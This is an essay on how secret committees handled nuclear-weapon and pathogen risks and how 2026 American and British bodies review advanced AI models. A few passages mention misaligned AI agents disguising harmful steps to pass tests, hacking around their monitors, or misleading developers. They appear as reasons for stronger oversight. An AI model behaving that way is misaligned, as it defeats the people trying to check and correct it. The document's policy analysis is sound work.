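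Officials may therefore be more worried than they admit in public. Soares says that those who agree with him can't solve the problem until many more officials, in the United States and abroad, get involved. Each of these officials might privately take the danger seriously but keep quiet for fear of sounding ridiculous to colleagues who are silent for the same reason. Open discussion would let them learn that others are worried too. By the summer of 2025, some politicians in both American parties were talking openly about the danger. *Will elected officials recognize this as a real threat?*, on If Anyone Builds It, the website for Soares's book, quotes one who feared that the race to be first in AI might be "the race to be the first to lose control".

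Soares is a campaigner, and he may remember the encouraging dinners better than the discouraging ones. Politicians also risk little by expressing worry, and none of these statements shows that open discussion led to a decision. The Manhattan Project shows that officials can do something enormous in secret, but its leaders mainly had to spend money and give orders to people who worked for them. A government would probably need a law to stop private companies from training a dangerous model, and legislators would have to explain the law's purpose to those companies and their investors.

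## How secret committees handled nuclear weapons and dangerous pathogens

Much of the argument about leaving AGI to secret committees depends on guesses about whether such groups judge danger well. Governments have left other grave technical dangers to secret committees, and enough of the records are now public to see how well some of them judged the danger.

### Setting fire to the air

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller estimated what a hydrogen bomb might do. This weapon, which physicists called the Super, would use an atomic bomb to start nuclear fusion in light elements. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) recounts that Teller's first equations, which used only rough approximations, suggested the bomb might also ignite the light elements in the earth's crust. By the time Robert Oppenheimer held a conference in Berkeley that summer, more realistic numbers no longer suggested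 this would happen.

Teller also raised the fear that an ordinary atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. According to Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, he took it to other physicists, including Hans Bethe, who headed the project's theoretical division.

A 1946 report by three Manhattan Project scientists argues that a nuclear bomb would not start a spreading fusion fire in the atmosphere, though the wartime calculation may have differed in detail. Such a fire can spread only if newly heated air gains energy from fusion faster than it loses energy. The most worrying reaction was between two nitrogen nuclei. The fast particles it produced would pass energy to electrons, which would radiate it away. Because air is transparent, most of this radiation would escape instead of heating the air further. Where the scientists were unsure, they deliberately overestimated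 the danger, for example by assuming that each reaction released the most energy possible, and the losses still exceeded the gains. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes their conclusion that no self-sustaining chain of reactions was likely.

They were not completely certain. The safety margin shrank as the assumed temperature rose, and they ended the report by calling for more work because the argument was complicated and lacked good experimental support.

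The physicist Arthur Compton reportedly called igniting the atmosphere the ultimate catastrophe and said it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk it. He reportedly also said that he would have stopped the tests if the chance had been above three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* doubts that any meaningful calculation could have produced such a figure, and notes that the 1946 report contains nothing resembling a risk estimate. If Compton did use a threshold, he and perhaps a few colleagues chose it for everyone on Earth. There is no known record of the scientists asking the President or Congress to approve it.

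The closed group at Los Alamos correctly concluded that an atomic bomb would not ignite the atmosphere, and disagreement seems to have been easy. Anyone there could check the calculations, and all the physicists had reason to avoid such a disaster. Outsiders had less influence. In 1946 Percy Bridgman, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist who admitted he knew little about nuclear physics, worried in a letter that an underwater test might ignite the sea. He thought the argument for taking even a slight risk was very weak. The letter reached General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, but it isn't clear that it changed anything.

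A public dispute seems to have led to a better calculation of whether a nuclear bomb could set the atmosphere on fire. In 1975 H.C. Dudley, a radiation physicist, warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that one could, and other scientists, including Bethe, correctly replied that he was wrong. Four years later two scientists at the Livermore weapons laboratory published a study of what such a fire would require. The oceans would need about twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as they contain, and somebody would have to set off a bomb of 20 million megatons.

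This success supports only limited conclusions, because if the physicists had been wrong, nobody would have survived to record the failure. Weapon designers working in similar secrecy made a large error in another fusion calculation. They expected the 1954 Castle Bravo test to yield about 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because a form of lithium they had treated as nearly inert took part in the reaction. Fallout sickened people on nearby islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

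### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. Some American scientists and officials wanted to respond with a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, then called the Super. President Truman had apparently not heard of the weapon until early October that year, according to History Today's *The Development of the Hydrogen Bomb*.

The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of nuclear weapons, asked its General Advisory Committee of scientists, chaired by Oppenheimer, what to do about the hydrogen bomb. *General Advisory Committee's Majority and Minority Reports on Building the H-Bomb* (1949) put the chance of producing the weapon within five years at better than even, if people worked on it imaginatively and together. The bomb would release 100 to 1,000 times as much energy as existing atomic bombs. Once designers solved the problem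 of igniting it, they could make it as large as they liked by adding more deuterium, which was cheap.

None of the eight members present would endorse a high-priority programme to build the Super. Six of them wanted the United States to promise unconditionally not to build it, because it might become "a weapon of genocide" and because they thought the country could retaliate about as effectively with its existing atomic bombs. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called the Super "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but would have invited other countries to join the promise. They thought the United States could probably detect another country's test even without an inspection system.

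The document is frank and includes signed statements of disagreement, which gives some support to the view that experts speak more freely in private. But the committee recommended declassifying enough for a public statement, which could explain how destructive the weapon would be and that it had no known civilian use. The statement would leave out how to ignite the bomb and what part tritium, a form of hydrogen, would play. These scientists had access to some of the most dangerous secrets in the world, and they saw no difficulty in telling the public about the decision while keeping the technical details secret.

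The Commission passed the question to Truman with the committee's advice in an appendix. In its memorandum, published in *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949, National Security Affairs*, the Commission acknowledged that it could not make the final decision. Truman then took advice from Secretary of State Dean Acheson, Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson and the Commission's chairman, David Lilienthal, who had been receptive to the scientists' objections. Teller and Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, were among those pushing hard for the weapon. Truman complained that he was "being blitzed into the thing by the military establishment", though according to History Today he had little real doubt about what he would decide.

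On 31 January 1950, Truman announced the decision in *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950), saying he had directed the Commission "to continue its work on all forms of atomic weapons", including the hydrogen bomb. The word "continue" made it sound as if hardly anything had been decided. In a letter to Lilienthal the same day (*Page 4 from Truman. Papers of Harry S Truman. President's Secretary's Files*, 1950), he ordered the Commission to find out whether a thermonuclear weapon was technically feasible and told Lilienthal to release no further official information about the subject without presidential approval. Citizens now knew that the government was pursuing the bomb, but not that its own scientific advisers had opposed this or why.

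The advisory committee had warned that the only way to find out whether the Super worked was to build one and set it off, so the order to study its feasibility was less modest than it sounded. Officials saw this difficulty too. The National Security Council's *NSC 68* quotes the paper behind Truman's decision, which raised the question of whether a feasibility programme would prejudge more fundamental choices. After a successful test, a government would have a working design, a trained staff and worried generals, and would find it much harder to refuse the weapon than in 1950.

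Scientists outside the circle could now argue about the decision, but only after others had made it. On 5 February the council of the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) called for a new high-level commission to reconsider atomic policy, as the *Washington Post* and the columnist Walter Lippmann had done. Reporters asked Truman and Acheson about the proposal, but work on the bomb went ahead. In August, the Los Alamos report *Status of the Thermonuclear Program* (1950) still could not establish whether any thermonuclear weapon was feasible. The United States tested one in November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb that used fusion in August 1953.

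Oppenheimer was able to dissent in secret in 1949, but his opposition to the Super counted against him in the security investigations of 1953 and 1954, after which the Commission withdrew his clearance. The government did not declassify most of the committee's report until 1974, so for 25 years the public could not read it and judge who had been right. Herbert York, the first director of Livermore, a laboratory founded largely to work on such weapons, wrote in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the committee's opposition appeared basically correct in retrospect.

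It is much harder to show that openness would have changed the decision. Americans had just learned that Stalin had the atomic bomb, and they might have demanded a bigger one. The advisers could be wrong too. They thought it far from certain that the Soviet Union would produce a hydrogen bomb within a decade. Galison and Bernstein also show that several of them kept changing their minds. Oppenheimer supported the Super during the war, opposed it in late 1945, backed work on it again from 1947 and turned against it in 1949. His understanding of the physics changed much less often than his position, which fits Dahl's point that knowing about a weapon doesn't settle whether to build it.

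Secrecy did determine who could pressure the President. Generals, a powerful senator and enthusiastic weapon designers knew about the question while it was still open. Most of the people who might have pushed the other way learned about it through leaks or when Truman announced his decision.

### Warheads in a fire

A nuclear weapon can be dangerous even if nobody means to use it. If a bomber burns, the ordinary explosive around a warhead's nuclear core may go off and scatter plutonium. Heat or crushing may also send current through the electrical parts in ways the designers didn't intend. In 1968 the Defense Department set limits for these risks. The chance of a warhead detonating prematurely in an accident was not to exceed one in a million.

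Four years later Sandia, the laboratory that designs the non-nuclear parts of American weapons, had a safer electrical system. It contained two "strong links", which closed only after an operator had entered the right code and the weapon had moved as it would in flight. It also had a "weak link" that failed early in a fire and broke the circuit. A less sensitive explosive would help keep plutonium from spreading, but it had only about two-thirds as much energy per pound, so a warhead using it was heavier for the same yield.

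*The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001) describes how engineers at the laboratory tried to make older nuclear bombs safer. By the end of 1973, Bob Peurifoy, a director there, had concluded that the bombs carried by aircraft were a serious safety risk. In February 1974, Sandia's management rejected his plan to refit them. One objection was that a refit would suggest Sandia had been imperfect, and another was that new weapons would eventually replace the old ones.

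In November 1974 Glenn Fowler, a Sandia vice president, put the concerns in a letter to the government. He recommended retiring or refitting seven types of weapon and replacing four more over the next decade. Until then, he wanted the military to keep these weapons on aircraft ready for take-off only where national security absolutely required it. According to Stevens, the government mostly responded by asking for more studies.

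Sandia kept trying by showing visitors weapon parts that fire and crushing had damaged, and by 1990 about 5,000 people had received the briefing. Engineers had found the fault and thousands of people with clearances had heard about it, but some older weapons stayed in service because the people who could change that had other priorities and nobody outside could ask them why. This is evidence against the view that the main problem with a secret project is that too few people look for its mistakes.

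The dispute came to centre on the SRAM-A, a short-range nuclear missile that bombers carried while on alert. In 1988 Peurifoy invited the government's Nuclear Weapons Council to a briefing and got no reply. In 1989 Sandia's president sent a softened letter to a less senior official and got no reply either. That April Senator John Glenn happened to be in New Mexico to campaign for a colleague, and Peurifoy briefed him during a tour of the laboratory. Glenn was about to see the new Secretary of Energy and promised to raise the matter.

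The safety problems became public in May 1990, more than fifteen years after Peurifoy reached his conclusion. The Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Warhead Safety Problems Cited* (1990) reported that Energy Department officials assured a Senate committee all the weapons were now safe, but testimony from the directors of the weapons laboratories undercut this claim. A *Washington Post* story followed within days. In June, Secretary of Defense Dick Cheney ordered the missiles taken off the alert bombers, and the House Armed Services Committee appointed three physicists under Sidney Drell to examine the whole arsenal.

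*Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), the Drell panel's report for the House Armed Services Committee, expressed concern that serious issues "known for at least a decade" had gone unattended for so long. Two earlier reviews had raised the same complaint. The panel's physicists identified a plausible reason. The armed service that would use a weapon chaired the groups that reviewed its safety, and most members usually reported to that service, so an officer who found a fault might harm his career. The physicists recommended independent teams to look for flaws, which could take disagreements with the designers directly to the secretaries of defense and energy. They published most of the report and kept the details of particular weapons classified.

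Stevens took part in the events and admired Peurifoy, and he admits that others may interpret them differently. The weapons may also have been less dangerous than their critics feared. Kidder, in *Assessment of the Safety of US Nuclear Weapons*, called their nuclear safety record perfect because no accident had ever caused a nuclear explosion. The Drell panel agreed and praised the armed services' care, but warned that a successful and lucky record could breed complacency. The Los Alamos Study Group's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* later judged that weapon retirements and safer handling had resolved most of the panel's concerns.

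The closed system also corrected some mistakes without help from Congress or the press. From 1960, official rules required safety reviews to include minority views. In a 1970 review of the Polaris missile submarines, reviewers worried that a knowledgeable crew member could get past metal shields and launch a missile. After the Navy offered some remedies, two reviewers withdrew their objection, leaving only Dick Shay, a civilian member, opposed. His agency then arranged a demonstration of how easily someone could penetrate the shield, and the Navy had to make changes that cost millions of dollars. Sandia's analysts also found that a single electrical fault could fire the launch circuits of the Army's Sprint missile, and the circuits were corrected before deployment.

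Shay had a recorded dissent, a superior who backed him, and a test that anyone in the room could understand. Peurifoy also had good evidence, but he was asking the government to refit or retire a large part of its bomber arsenal.

### Two flu papers

In 2011 two groups of scientists, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, reported making versions of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it did not spread easily from person to person. The experiments might help health officials recognise a dangerous strain in nature, but they might also help somebody make one.

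The US government sent both papers to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts. The members' names were public, but they considered the unpublished papers in private. In December 2011 they unanimously advised the authors and journals to publish the general conclusions and leave out the details that would let others repeat the work. *Science* and *Nature* held the papers back, although the board could not force them to. In January 2012 flu researchers voluntarily paused such experiments for what they planned to be 60 days, but the pause lasted about a year.

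People could argue with the board because they knew what it had recommended. In February 2012 a meeting at the World Health Organization favoured publishing the papers in full after a delay. Officials were struggling to find a workable way to give the details only to scientists who needed them. The board met again in March, read revised papers and heard new information, some of it in closed session. It then voted unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to support publishing Fouchier's. Both papers had appeared by early summer.

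Michael Osterholm, a board member who voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, complained in a leaked letter to the government that the March meeting had been designed to produce the result it did. He could be right, but the board might also have changed its mind for good reasons. The revised papers explained the risk more clearly, and none of the ferrets that caught Fouchier's virus through the air had died. Nobody is known to have used either paper to make a weapon, but that is little evidence of whether publishing them was wise, since a small risk usually doesn't lead to harm.

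For a closed channel, this was fairly open. The public could not see the disputed details, but it knew who the advisers were, what they recommended, how they voted, roughly why, and that they disagreed. This gave outsiders enough information to argue about whether the second recommendation was better than the first, though it did not settle the question.

### Reviewers without names

The government stopped funding some experiments of this kind in October 2014 and lifted the pause in December 2017. From then on, a group of federal officials would review any proposal the Department of Health and Human Services was considering funding that was likely to create an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen, meaning one that scientists had made more transmissible or more deadly. The department did not publish the reviewers' names or their reasons.

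In 2018 the US Department of Health and Human Services approved flu work by Fouchier's and Kawaoka's laboratories. The public found out in February 2019, when *Science* reported it. The department said it kept the reviews confidential because they contained proprietary information and details of competing grant applications.

Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Harvard, and Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, objected in the *Washington Post* that month. They argued that a government funding experiments that could start a pandemic should explain publicly why the benefits justified the risk. Both had long doubted that anybody should do such experiments, so they would probably have disliked the decision even if the government had explained it. But they could not respond to reasons they had never seen, and scientists who supported the work could not use those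 reasons to defend it.

Confidentiality keeps researchers' plans from competitors and can protect reviewers from threats. But the National Institutes of Health publishes the names of the scientists on the panels that judge ordinary grants, and it would be odd to be more secretive about reviewing research that could cause a pandemic. In January 2023 the GAO recommended that the department tell Congress and the public more about who took part in the reviews and what expertise they had.

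A broader federal policy on risky pathogen research, issued in May 2024, was due to take effect in May 2025. The day before, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 120 days, and to suspend federal funding for dangerous experiments of this kind until they had. His order also called for public information about the research that the new rules would cover. Publishing a list of projects in 2018 would have revealed that the flu experiments had approval, but not why, so it matters whether the rules that apply in 2026 also require reviewers to publish their reasons.

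The anonymous reviewers may have judged very well, but outsiders cannot tell. None of the experiments they approved is known to have caused an outbreak, but that would probably also be true if they had approved every proposal without reading it.

### How much the record can show

Five cases are a small sample, and not a random one. Historians write about committees that quarrelled or whose members later felt guilty, and they may not write about a committee that quietly prevented a disaster. The Polaris story is known largely because a redacted version of Sandia's internal history became public. Stevens mentions a fuller classified version that contains the outcomes of other contentious events. These may include both successes and failures, so they could make the record of closed bodies look better or worse.

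Governments have also ignored published warnings about pandemics for years, so secrecy didn't necessarily cause the long delay over warheads. Money, rivalry between agencies and the hope that new weapons would soon replace the old ones might have delayed an open programme too. Still, the timing suggests that publicity helped, because Sandia had complained for more than fifteen years and the missiles came off the bombers within weeks of the hearings and the newspaper story. A new Secretary of Energy and the end of the Cold War had also made the change easier.

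The best defence of nuclear secrecy is that it may have stopped more countries from getting the bomb. That benefit would be huge and might outweigh everything that went wrong here. It is hard to measure because weapons-grade uranium and plutonium are difficult to make, and treaties and alliances have also discouraged countries from trying. Soviet spies got around the secrecy early on, but it might have slowed countries with less capable spies. This defence mostly covers designs and materials, though, because moral objections such as Fermi's view that the hydrogen bomb was evil would have taught foreign engineers little about how to build one.

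The closed groups often did well on technical questions. The physicists were right that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere, the General Advisory Committee's five-year estimate for the Super held up, and Sandia's engineers found real faults in the weapons. Problems more often arose later, when someone had to accept the drawbacks of acting on the experts' findings or decide whether a risk was worth taking.

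### Where AI differs

Some of this applies directly to AGI. As with the Super, developers may not be able to tell from theory what a more capable system will do, so a programme meant only to study whether AGI is feasible could end up building it. Safety measures also reduce performance. A military that didn't want a heavier warhead had the same sort of reason to delay them as a company that doesn't want a slower model. An agency that hopes to use a powerful AI system may be a poor choice to chair the committee that reviews the system's safety.

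The comparison with the fear of igniting the atmosphere is much weaker. Physicists in the 1940s knew the relevant forces well and could exaggerate every danger and still find a margin of safety. Nobody can do an equivalent calculation for the goals of a neural network. Warheads also change little after they enter service, so the government could afford to act slowly. Companies replace their leading AI models every few months, so they would go through dozens of them during a fifteen-year delay.

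A secret committee's power also depends on who owns the technology. American nuclear weapons belong to the government, so Cheney could order missiles taken off bombers. Private companies build the most advanced AI systems, often with their own money. A secret committee that found a dangerous fault in one would have to persuade the company or have legal power over it. If the company refused, the committee could not easily appeal to the public without giving up its secrecy. The pathogen reviewers could recommend that the government not fund an experiment, but withholding a grant would not stop a company that doesn't need one.

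Secrecy would also protect less with AI than with nuclear weapons, because most of the basic techniques for training large models are in published papers and thousands of people know how to use them. There is no AI equivalent of plutonium, though advanced chips are scarce enough for a government to track. Flu research is a closer comparison, because the methods are shared by scientists in many countries, and a committee in Washington can control only some of them. The comparison is still imperfect. The board had several months to consider two papers, while an AI committee would face many constantly changing models, and AI systems can act on their own.

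The public also has far more direct experience of AI than it had of warheads. Millions of people use AI models every day and notice when the models lie or break things, so a government could not conceal every fault. But the most advanced models are likely to run only inside companies at first, where the public has much less chance of noticing faults.

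## The closed government channels for advanced AI in 2026

Officials who review advanced AI in 2026 deal with private companies and can usually only request their cooperation, whereas the American officials who reviewed warheads and flu experiments dealt with weapons their government owned or research it paid for. To handle the danger of misaligned AGI on everyone's behalf, a state body would need people who understand the technology, independence from developers and politicians, and the power to examine a model or stop its use. Outsiders would also need to learn enough about the body's work to judge it. Several bodies meet some of these requirements, but none meets all of them.

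### Thirty days with the government

President Trump created the main American channel on 2 June 2026 with the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified way to measure AI models' cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and helps protect the government's own, decides whether a model is capable enough to be a "covered frontier model". The developer may then let the government examine the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", outside organisations that the government helps the developer choose for early access.

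Any company can decline, and the order states that it does not authorise a mandatory licence or permit for new models. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that an early draft would have made the reviews mandatory, and that the version Trump postponed in May allowed 90 days instead of 30. He did so abruptly, after the White House had already invited top AI executives, as Lennett (2026) recounts in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. He explained that he didn't want the government to slow down innovation, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

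The NSA is a sensible choice to judge whether a model is dangerously good at hacking. Hacking also matters for loss of control, because a system that can break into computers may be able to get around the people monitoring it. But a cyber test measures only part of a model's ability to undermine human control, and it doesn't show whether the model tends to use that ability. A model that was a mediocre hacker but very good at misleading its developers might never count as a covered frontier model. The order's section on crime has a similar gap, because it directs prosecutors to pursue people who use AI to break into computers but doesn't address an AI agent that does so without being asked.

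Officials who help choose the trusted partners can also grant access as a favour. In August, De Mooy (2026) wrote in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that roughly 100 organisations had access under unpublished criteria. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that the government could use such a role against companies it was in conflict with. Anthropic was already one of them. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in March after it refused to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons, and a federal judge later called the move "Orwellian".

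### The Commerce Department's testing centre

The government's best-known AI testers work at the Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The center began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. It got its present name in autumn 2026, when Trump ordered agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

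By May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 assessments, including some of unreleased models, and had voluntary testing agreements with Google, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that many people think the centre has some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead OpenAI's work on alignment. The centre's staff are probably better able than anyone else in the American government to tell whether a model has picked up the wrong goal.

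But the centre's regular tests concentrate on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical weapons, and there is no standard way to test how safely AI agents behave. In *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor told the Associated Press that older tests of an agent that books flights would check only whether it had booked the right flight. An agent could pass despite making a huge mistake on the way, and a tester would have to go through every step to notice. A misaligned agent would presumably be even harder to catch, since it might try to make each step look innocent.

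That kind of testing needs skilled people, and the centre has little money to pay them. Congress gave it $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Jay Obernolte, the Republican congressman who sponsored a bill to give the centre a permanent legal basis, thinks it will eventually need about $100 million a year, though his bill provides $20 million.

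The centre's leadership has been unstable too. In April the White House removed the new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started. Officials were concerned about his ties to Anthropic, where he had worked. That concern was reasonable, since he would have had to assess his former employer, but he had given up his Anthropic equity to take the job. Transformer attributes his removal partly to the administration's dislike of the company. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. In November the centre still had no permanent director, and the head of its parent institute was filling in.

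In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of AI models. Congress began asking why in August. By then OpenAI, whose models the centre tests, had urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support. This may mean that the company values outside testing, or that it isn't much afraid of a tester with no power over it. Nobody in the government or at the companies has a legal duty to act on what the centre finds.

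### Secret by law or merely unpublished

Trump's order made the cyber tests classified. It also mentioned confidentiality and nondisclosure when companies give the government access to their models, but it didn't require the framework for how companies take part to be secret. Officials finished the framework by the beginning of August. At a meeting, they told a handful of technology firms that they would not publish it but would hold a public event to promote it, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*. Firms that weren't at the meeting then had to decide, without knowing the terms, whether to volunteer for a review.

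Neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results of a review, or even say who took part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that his company had submitted its new Astra model for review and that the process was "productive". Readers could not learn from this what the reviewers tested or found.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the documents under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and then sued (Allen 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). In September it narrowed its request to the framework's text, the identity of the trusted partners, the legal authority for the arrangement, and the terms on which companies could join a related clearinghouse. On 30 October the White House's cyber office, replying for four parts of the government, refused to release any of the 30 records (60 pages) it had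 found. It refused despite an agreement in September (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

The reply did list what the government was withholding, including a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). In Pozen's terms this is a shallow secret, because outsiders know the document's title, date and length. They can ask a judge whether the government has good grounds for hiding it.

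The government gave three grounds for withholding the seven pages:

- Exemption 1, which covers properly classified information.
- Exemption 3, which covers information that another statute protects.
- Exemption 5, which covers privileged material, such as advice that officials gave before making a decision.

Exemption 5 seems a poor reason to withhold a finished policy, because courts generally don't let agencies use it to hide rules they have adopted. A White House official had confirmed in early August that the framework was final, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The first two exemptions could be stronger, though nobody outside the government can tell without seeing the text. Even if the document is properly classified, officials chose to classify it and could declassify it.

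The reasons for withholding information therefore differ a good deal.

| What outsiders can't see | Why |
|---|---|
| The cyber tests that decide which models are covered | The June order makes them classified |
| The text of the framework | Officials decided not to publish it, then claimed in court that it was exempt from disclosure |
| The results of reviews and the names of participants | Nobody has to publish them |
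| The testing centre's recent reports | The administration told the centre to stop publishing |

The last of these is the hardest to defend as protection of state secrets. When the Commerce Department renamed the centre in 2025, it told the centre to lead *unclassified* evaluations, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. Some reports might still contain a company's trade secrets or describe a flaw that attackers could use, but the centre could leave those parts out, as the GAO did with its chatbot prompts.

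Some critics of the secret framework accept that parts of it should be classified. Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* says the government should withhold details that would help someone carry out a cyberattack, but has no reason to hide the definition of a covered model. De Mooy points to export controls, where the government has for decades published the key lengths at which encryption software falls under the rules while keeping its assessment methods classified.

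A developer who knows a published threshold can aim just below it, as De Mooy acknowledges about thresholds based on computing power. The government could reasonably keep the exact score secret, but companies still need to know what kinds of ability will trigger a review. In October, Democrats were still pressing the White House about the framework (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*).

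### Moving closer to the White House

In the summer of 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to block Mythos and Fable, two of Anthropic's most capable models. De Mooy writes that the shutdown lasted 19 days. Customers who had built products on the models lost access without warning.

The testing centre had little to do with the decision. Its staff seem to have tested the model days before it went offline, and Fall was reportedly briefed on what it could do. But according to Transformer, the decision resulted from a struggle for influence among people close to the president, including Chief of Staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, David Sacks and several business leaders. Wiles and Bessent then pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access.

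This is the best argument for bringing the testers closer to the White House. In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials there, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official said problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to the decisions. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

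Supporters of the change say, plausibly, that it could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. A tester who works for the president's science adviser is more likely to be present when officials decide about the next model like Mythos. Kratsios told a House hearing in July that the centre "can certainly benefit from more resources", and an ally in the White House may help persuade Congress to provide them.

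There is little sign of either benefit so far. About six months before the October plan, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre, according to a senior Commerce official. In those six months the centre stopped publishing and lost another director, and its annual allocation was still $10 million in November. Six months is too short to expect a larger budget, but a centre that had gained influence might have kept the right to publish its reports.

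Critics fear that officials will alter or mute findings that embarrass the technology industry. The Associated Press story contains no example of this. But now that the centre has stopped publishing, outsiders can't detect such changes by comparing what the testers wrote with what the White House later says. Informal reporting makes this worse because it may leave no record of who told the testers to do what, whereas a formal change would produce an order or memorandum that legislators could ask for.

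### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal AI policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report directly to Trump and Wiles, according to Gulf News' *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI*.

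This body is closer to the president than any other official body working on AI, so it should have a lot of influence if closeness brings influence. But it has much less expertise of its own. Clayton is a former federal prosecutor and financial regulator, and none of the four is an AI safety researcher. They could borrow CAISI's testers, but there are few of them, and their funding doesn't cover the work they already have.

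The task force can also use its members' authority. The FTC can investigate companies and the Pentagon can refuse to buy from them, but these are not powers to inspect a model or stop a training run. STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026) reports that the group has 120 days to study AI's risks and opportunities and recommend what the government should do. If the period began with the announcement, it ends at the start of February 2027. The group will also study how companies report hacks and other AI incidents, and how the government could respond better under its existing powers.

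Its aims may conflict. Trump gave it the task of keeping America the world leader in AI, and Clayton told the *Wall Street Journal* that "the risk of not being first is high". An official who believes this will find it hard to recommend a delay, even with good evidence that a model is misaligned. The Drell panel found a similar problem with warheads, where the armed service that wanted a weapon chaired the group that reviewed its safety. Trump has also repeatedly called warnings about AI a hoax, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*.

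Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal think tank, thinks the appointments of Clayton and Michael show that the administration is treating model safety as a national-security matter that calls for secrecy and executive discretion. He fears this approach will overshadow consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. Ferguson's appointment is slight evidence against that, because the FTC's job includes protecting consumers. The task force is also supposed to talk to public-interest and religious groups. Those groups could tell officials their concerns, but they would need to see some of the evidence to say anything useful about a particular model.

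For now, much of the checking is up to the companies. Days before Trump announced the task force, leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House to work with "independent auditors". The administration has not said how it will monitor compliance, and companies can limit what outside evaluators see or stop using them. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil-rights group that works on technology, asks what government testing is for if the companies can set up their own evaluations or hire someone else to do them.

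### Britain's institute

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a testing body, has close ties to politicians and the intelligence services but remains publicly visible. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's adviser on AI. In September 2025 the government appointed a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's communications-intelligence agency, as AISI's interim director. The institute also works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which helps defend the country against hackers.

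AISI has about eight times the budget of its American counterpart, CAISI, according to the Associated Press. Transformer puts the ratio at almost six because it adds a federal loan to CAISI's $10 million, for a total of about $15 million. AISI also has more than three times as many staff.

Outsiders can read about some of what those staff find. OpenAI published a document on the model's abilities and risks when it released GPT-5.6, and Anthropic did the same for Mythos and Fable. Both documents list several vulnerabilities that AISI discovered and none from the American centre. Transformer treats this as a sign that AISI has been better at the work. That may be true, but the American centre could also have found flaws that the companies left out of their documents, so the lists are better evidence of what reaches the public than of who is more skilled.

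The company writes this kind of document, so it can give a finding a paragraph or half a sentence, and it can explain why the flaw no longer matters. Readers need to hear from AISI itself to know how serious it thought a problem was. The institute also has no regulatory powers, although it advises other parts of government that do. Its testers could tell ministers that a model was unsafe, but they couldn't order an American company to withdraw it.

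Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law and AI, told Transformer that it would be good for the United States to have AISI's capabilities, since the leading companies are American. Transformer cautions that copying the institute may not work, partly because the two governments are organised differently. In Britain, a chief technology officer who also advises the prime minister can take a warning straight to the top of government. American testers would have to get it past several powerful officials who want different things.

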